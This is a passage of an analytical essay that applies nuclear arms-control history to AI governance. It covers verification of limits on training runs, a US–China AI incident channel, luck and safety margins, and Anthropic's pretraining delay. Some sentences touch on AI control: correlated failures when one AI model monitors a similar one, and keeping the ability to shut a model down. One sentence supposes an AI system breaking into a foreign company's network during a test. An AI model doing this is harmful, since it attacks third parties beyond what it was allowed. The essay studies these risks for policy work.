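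A norm against fully automated AI research would address the danger that most worries MAIM's supporters. Robichaud asks whether norms of precaution could emerge around powerful AI systems that improve themselves, and he sees a beginning in the worries AI company heads have expressed. Such a norm would forbid building a technology, while the nuclear taboo forbids only the use of nuclear weapons. It is therefore more like the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which was weaker than the taboo. Nine states have the bomb today, and several of them built it after the NPT opened for signature.

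Smaller accidents could help a norm form if the public hears about them and agrees on what caused them. That is another reason to record near misses from the start. But an accident that harms one country could persuade its government that it needs better AI than its rivals, as Hiroshima helped persuade Stalin that he needed a bomb quickly.

### Three inspections or seven

Norms are easier to keep when each side can see that the other is keeping them. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but an inspector could also be a spy.

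To see what the extra four inspections could achieve, suppose instruments record 20 suspicious tremors a year, inspectors choose which to investigate at random, and they always recognise a test site when they visit one.

| Secret tests in the year | Chance of catching at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 35% |
| Four | 51% | 85% |

If a cheater needs several tests to develop a useful weapon, seven inspections might well deter him when three might not. If a single test is enough, neither number is very reassuring. The right number therefore depends on how much cheating would matter, which is partly a political question. Each side's figure was its government's judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

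The talks failed, and the treaty that the two governments signed with Britain that summer left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspections. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers conducted more than a thousand underground tests afterwards. Negotiators working on AI could likewise limit only what satellites and power meters can detect. A treaty on the size of data centres, for example, would leave developers free to find better algorithms, as DeepSeek did with R1.

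### Why inspections threaten the inspected

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states so often fail to reach agreements that could benefit both sides. Each state needs to see enough to be sure that its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An inspector who counts missiles, for instance, also learns where they are.

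An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to reassure one side and safe for the other to give. Suppose China would trust a limit only if it could visit ten American data centres a year, and American generals think more than six visits would reveal too much. No number of visits satisfies both, even if each government sincerely wants the limit. Failed talks are therefore weak evidence that either side meant to cheat.

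Giving inspectors access to AI facilities might let rivals copy training methods or learn which cooling system or power line to attack. A state that expects its rivals to enforce limits by sabotage has even more reason to keep inspectors out.

### Daley's reference case

Daley works through a demanding example, an agreement between the United States and China about large training runs. It would require each side to declare in advance any run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers, and it would ban any run above that threshold unless inspectors could monitor it. The agreement would work in four steps:

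1. National law obliges AI labs, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that they cannot secretly alter.
2. A technical secretariat, which the two governments run jointly, receives narrowly defined records of how operators have used the chips.
3. The secretariat compares these with inventories of chips and other monitoring, and requests limited access to a site if something looks wrong.
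4. The governments respond to a significant breach in ways that they agreed on beforehand.

Each side would get a warning, but developers could still train models of any size. Daley chose this weaker bargain because rivals might accept it while they continue to compete. Even so, both must care more about avoiding surprise than about surprising the other. If a large enough lead in AI would let one country dominate the others for good, the country in front has no reason to warn anyone. Daley assumes, but doesn't claim to show, that the two sides have a shared interest in warning. MAIM's supporters think a small lead could become decisive. If they are right, this agreement is much less likely.

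Daley's central claim is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. When one side demands more detailed records, it also learns more about the other's methods. If the other side removes details to protect its secrets, some doubt about its compliance remains. The first side could use AI to get more out of the records it receives, but a tool that is better at finding hidden runs is also better at working out trade secrets. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

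The problems don't have to get worse every time. Suppose there is one hidden run in a year, and monitoring has an 80% chance of flagging it but also flags ten harmless projects. When the hidden run is flagged, the secretariat has 11 sites to check. If it can inspect only three, chosen at random, the overall chance of finding the run is about 22%. With seven inspections, it is about 51%. If better analysis then cuts the harmless alerts from ten to two, three inspections are enough to check every alert, and the chance rises to 80%. In this illustrative case, better tools give inspectors a better chance of finding the run while visiting fewer of the other side's sites. Daley's warning applies if the same tools also extract many more secrets from the records.

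Daley also describes hardware that could use cryptography to confirm how a chip was used without disclosing the details of the training. If it works, it would directly ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. But each side would need to trust the hardware, including any part the other side designed, and they would still need a way to find undeclared chips. Other countries that host chips would also have to cooperate.

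### Lessons from nuclear inspection

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn that people who borrow from nuclear verification often confuse two kinds. The IAEA checks whether a country is diverting material from its civilian nuclear programme to weapons, while arms-control verification checks whether rival states are keeping an agreement with each other. Arms-control verification has no standard form. The INF Treaty allowed extremely intrusive inspections, while the monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban works entirely at a distance.

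Daley's example needs both kinds. Each government would have to supervise its own companies, as a national nuclear regulator does, and the secretariat would have to satisfy a rival government. A company could cheat with its government's help or without its government's knowledge, and the other government would struggle to tell which had happened. An agreement that treats both cases alike might punish a government for an offence it was trying to stop.

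Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, and expect the same for AI. The history supports them. In 1963 the two superpowers couldn't agree on seven inspections a year. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and monitored what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Technology had improved, but the bigger change was that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement.

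They draw three lessons from this experience. Negotiators should use verification, because governments that are unsure of a rival's abilities are more likely to prepare for the worst. Negotiators also have to settle tedious definitions, since a treaty on "training runs" is useless if nobody can say when one run ends and another begins. Specialists should prepare the technical work even while a deal looks unlikely. The superpowers did some of this in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, two years before both countries ratified limits on the size of underground tests.

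Daley shows why good technical work may not be enough, but Panda and McKeon explain why it is still worth doing early. Their proposed exchange between verification experts seems a sensible place to start, because it would cost very little and the experts could practise on equipment that holds no secrets.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry announced that the first session had taken place during trade talks in September 2026, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. A few days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

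Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They don't restrain either side's AI development, and they come with no verification or enforcement. They are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. This aim is more modest than that of arms control, but the measures are easier to agree on because neither country has to give up much.

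The two governments planned another exchange for November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes an ambitious agenda. The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, what information they would share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

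Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The pledge on military decisions was the clearest result.

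It is unclear whether officials also held the planned exchange. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's reported remarks after the summit mention a separate session of the dialogue or the channel coming into operation. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the exchange. Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, so the talks have not stopped the competition that makes them necessary.

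### An announced channel and a working one

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear in September which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes found in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

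An announcement is weak evidence that a channel will work, because governments will announce one whether they want to prevent accidents or just want a successful summit. The Moscow hotline was first tested in a crisis four years after it opened. Even when a line exists, a government may not answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary.

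Stronger evidence that the channel works would come in stages. Officials could first name the people on duty at each end and run unannounced drills at night. Then one side could use the channel to report a real but minor incident, preferably an embarrassing one, such as an AI system that broke into a foreign company's network during a test. If the other side replied quickly and did not exploit the report, both would have some reason to trust the channel next time. Only a serious confrontation could show whether it works when one government suspects the other of lying.

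### A checklist for proposed agreements

Someone judging an AI agreement can start with four questions.

**What does it observe?** Ideally, the agreement tracks something that a cheater needs and can't easily hide, such as large numbers of chips or a great deal of electricity. "Dangerous AI" can't be observed until someone defines it. It also matters whether dangerous work could move to areas the agreement doesn't cover, as nuclear tests moved underground.

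**Who observes compliance?** In 1963 each superpower could detect the other's atmospheric tests with its own instruments, so neither had to rely on the other's honesty. An agreement based on self-reporting depends most on the honesty of whoever has the most to hide. If inspectors need permission to visit a site, the government should have to answer within a fixed time.

**How soon would someone detect a breach?** Detection has to come before the cheater gets what it wanted. Suppose a banned training run takes 90 days. If operators send in records every 30 days, analysts need 20 days to review them and negotiations over access take 45, inspectors could arrive on day 95, after the run has finished. Cutting the negotiations to 10 days would bring that forward to day 60. These numbers are illustrative, but negotiators could replace them with results from exercises.

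In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash near the southern tip of Africa that looked like an atmospheric nuclear test. Experts disagreed about what it was, and no state ever faced a penalty. An AI agreement should list responses to violations that governments would really carry out, such as more inspections, cuts in chip supplies or the other side ending its restraint. If the only response is sabotage, the agreement has the same dangers as MAIM.

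| Question | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Daley's reference case | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it observe? | Explosions in the air, in space and under water | Use of covered chips, and declared training runs | Serious AI incidents, with no public definition |
| Who observes it? | Each state, with its own instruments | Companies, national authorities and a joint secretariat | Each government reports its own incidents |
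| How soon? | Usually within days | Depends on the records and on access | No public deadline |
| What follows? | No fixed penalty, but states may withdraw | Responses agreed in advance | Nothing public |

The test ban lasted despite a weak answer to the last question, partly because breaches were easy to detect and states could still test underground. An AI agreement would need a stronger answer, because breaches would usually be harder to detect. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could fill two of the gaps in the last column by publishing a list of incidents that each side must report and a deadline for doing so.

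## If luck gets the credit: less exposure and more margin

Suppose historians concluded that the world had survived since 1949 by luck. The nuclear record would then support neither threats of sabotage nor treaties as ways to stabilise AI, because neither deterrence nor institutions would explain that survival. In the earlier credit calculation, the chance that the nuclear regime was robust would fall to zero, and so would the credit. Someone whose confidence in an AI plan had risen from 50% to 60% because of nuclear history should go back to 50%.

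Our estimates of how well controls work should not fall to zero. A driver who got home with faulty brakes because the roads were empty has no reason to trust the brakes or to remove them. Controls can also reduce the risk without reducing it enough. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence and treaties cut the chance of nuclear war since 1949 from 80% to 50%. The chance of avoiding war would still have been only 50%, but without the controls it would have been 20%. So even if luck explains nuclear survival, it doesn't follow that an AI regime would fail or that having none would be safer.

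### What counts as luck

Anyone who calls survival lucky is claiming both that the good outcome was improbable and that the controls did not cause it. Pelopidas's 2020 account of nuclear luck helps to separate these claims, either of which can be true without the other.

| What produced the outcome | The outcome was secure | It could easily have gone otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Intended controls | A robust regime | A narrow escape, such as the single switch that held at Goldsboro |
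| Something else | Safety nobody designed, such as fear that would have restrained any leader | Luck, such as the Soviet fighters running low on fuel while chasing Maultsby |

After a narrow escape, planners can strengthen the control that worked. If fear kept everyone safe, they can avoid weakening it. But they can't strengthen or preserve luck, so they have to rely on it less often and limit the damage when they are unlucky.

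Calling an outcome lucky means that the regime could not count on the same causes next time. Maultsby's escape certainly had causes, as a coin toss does, including the fighters' fuel tanks and the distance they had flown. Historians can often judge whether an outcome was lucky only after they have found its causes. The objection that "luck" merely names causes nobody has found does apply to people who say "luck" whenever the evidence runs out. If an archive showed that Soviet commanders had ordered the fighters to hold back, the commanders' restraint would deserve some of the credit.

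Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, defines luck as the gap in risk management, where a danger slips past the people who should have prevented it and something outside their calculations keeps it from getting worse. Kalanyos considers luck impossible to calculate and criticises the researcher Alan Phillips for trying to put a probability on it. But engineers can estimate how often tyres burst, even though nobody can predict when a particular tyre will. If the odds really are unknowable, planners need more margin, because they can't work out how little would be enough.

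Scott Sagan accepts that luck played a part in the Cuban missile crisis but is reasonably wary of overstating it, since many other factors shaped the outcome. Luck and deterrence can also be closely connected. In the strategist Thomas Schelling's account of brinkmanship, as Kalanyos describes it, a leader lets "the situation get somewhat out of hand" so that the rival backs down. If the danger is real, even a successful threat depends partly on luck.

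### How long the luck has to last

The political scientist Matthew Rendall argues that an accident or miscalculation will eventually cause deterrence to fail, though perhaps not soon, and that later generations will suffer the consequences. Scouras's doubt about such arguments still applies, since the yearly risk might fall fast enough to prevent that failure. But if the yearly risk stays roughly constant, the length of a regime matters as much as its yearly failure rate, because the total risk over n years at a yearly rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

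All the rates in this table are illustrative, and the risk after an exit is treated as zero.

| Plan | Total risk over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Standoff at 1% a year for 50 years | 39% |
| Bridge at 5% a year for 3 years, then an exit | 14% |
| Bridge at 5% a year for 10 years, then an exit | 40% |
| Bridge at 5% a year for 3 years, no exit, then the 1% standoff | 47% |
| Bridge at 5% a year for 50 years, no exit | 92% |

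A bridge that is five times as dangerous per year can therefore be much safer than the standoff, but only if the exit arrives within about ten years. If the exit arrives either after three years or never, and planners can't return to the standoff, the bridge is the better choice only if the exit has at least a 68% chance of arriving. If they can return after three years, a 22% chance is enough. So anyone proposing a risky bridge should explain what would happen if the exit didn't arrive.

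For AI, an exit might be a reliable way to build and check very powerful systems, plus a way to stop anyone from building them unsafely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because it doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Lifland is right, a bridge at 5% a year has little or no advantage over the standoff.

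### Why quiet AI years count for less

Nuclear weapons have changed since the Cold War, but a warhead from the 1980s could destroy a city about as thoroughly as a new one. AI systems change much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. They work at METR, which evaluates AI systems and tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would take. At an illustrative rate of one doubling every four months, that length would grow eightfold in a year. Last year's safety record therefore comes from weaker systems, which may have caused no catastrophe because they weren't able to.

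Suppose, for illustration, that each quiet year counts half as much as the year after it. Then even an endless run of quiet years would count as only two full years of evidence (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). The method that gave 3.8% for nuclear war would never put the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk below 78%.

The growth rate is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. Slower growth would make old records useful for longer, but even if capabilities doubled only once a year, last year's record would concern systems half as capable as this year's.

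There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy" of leading the industry while setting an example on safety. The record may show that Anthropic can influence its competitors. But it is weaker evidence that the strategy will keep people safe from systems that can automate AI research, because Anthropic built most of that record with much less capable systems.

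### Building in margin

A regime has more margin if more things can go wrong before a catastrophe. One way to add margin is to use several safeguards that fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous event in ten and their failures are independent, one event in 100 gets past both. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, about one in 19 does. These numbers are illustrative, but the same problem could arise if a developer used one AI model to monitor another trained in the same way.

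Outside evaluators are more independent, though they may still rely on the company for evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know where they have to take METR's word but can't fully check its reasoning.

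A regime also needs to survive its first failure. Containing half of all failures reduces the risk as much as preventing half of them, but planners can sometimes contain a failure whose cause they never imagined. An AI project could limit what a new model can reach, keep the means to shut it down, and investigate an accident before continuing. Governments could begin with responses they can reverse, so that they don't destroy a data centre over a false accusation.

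In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) wants companies to release each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Users would find problems the company had missed, and developers could fix them before the next model inherited them. But public release also gives criminals access to the model. Patel's rule therefore makes most sense for models whose likely failures are small enough to learn from.

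Developers should also decide in advance when they will stop. People who have come through a near miss tend to feel safer, and a company with a nearly finished model has strong reasons to explain away a bad test. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could then use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, but only to deal with a specific incident.

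That rule would guarantee time for testing, but developers also need to decide which results would make them stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could hold the company to that promise more easily if it said in advance what evidence would convince it.

### What a six-week delay bought

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No accident or security breach had prompted the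 delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing its models.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most about 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

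Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They estimate that a 60-day rule would delay it by only 126 days, because researchers would keep using the previous, only slightly worse model. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct. Still, they suggest that a short wait after training every new model would slow progress more than one longer delay to pretraining.

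Days of delay also don't fully measure what Anthropic gained. If 100 people spent the six weeks on safety, they would do about 600 person-weeks of work, which might reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. But outsiders can't easily tell how much changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Evaluators inside the company could help answer that.

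### The case against caution

Slowing down AI might delay cures for diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that stopping would leave the technology to authoritarian states, and calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. By his account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that slowed down alone for a year could therefore lose its lead without making the world's most advanced AI any safer.

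A pause in training can also make the next model a bigger jump, because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. That may leave less chance to learn from small failures. Slowing down can prolong the dangerous period too. If a slowdown stretches the illustrative three-year bridge to five years, it has to cut the yearly risk from 5% to about 3% to keep the total risk the same.

Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is persuasive if the edge is close and stopping is safe, but much less so if another driver would take over the car. Under Lifland's plan, which tries to deal with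 both dangers, the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, it would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", because people's choices change the odds. Someone who credits nuclear survival to luck can agree, since people can still change the future risk. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's position depends on good practice and moderate caution being enough. If they aren't, developers will need to slow down much more, and may discover this late.

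In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It said that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Developing those tools would cost much less than a slowdown, and governments could develop them before agreeing on whether a slowdown will be needed.
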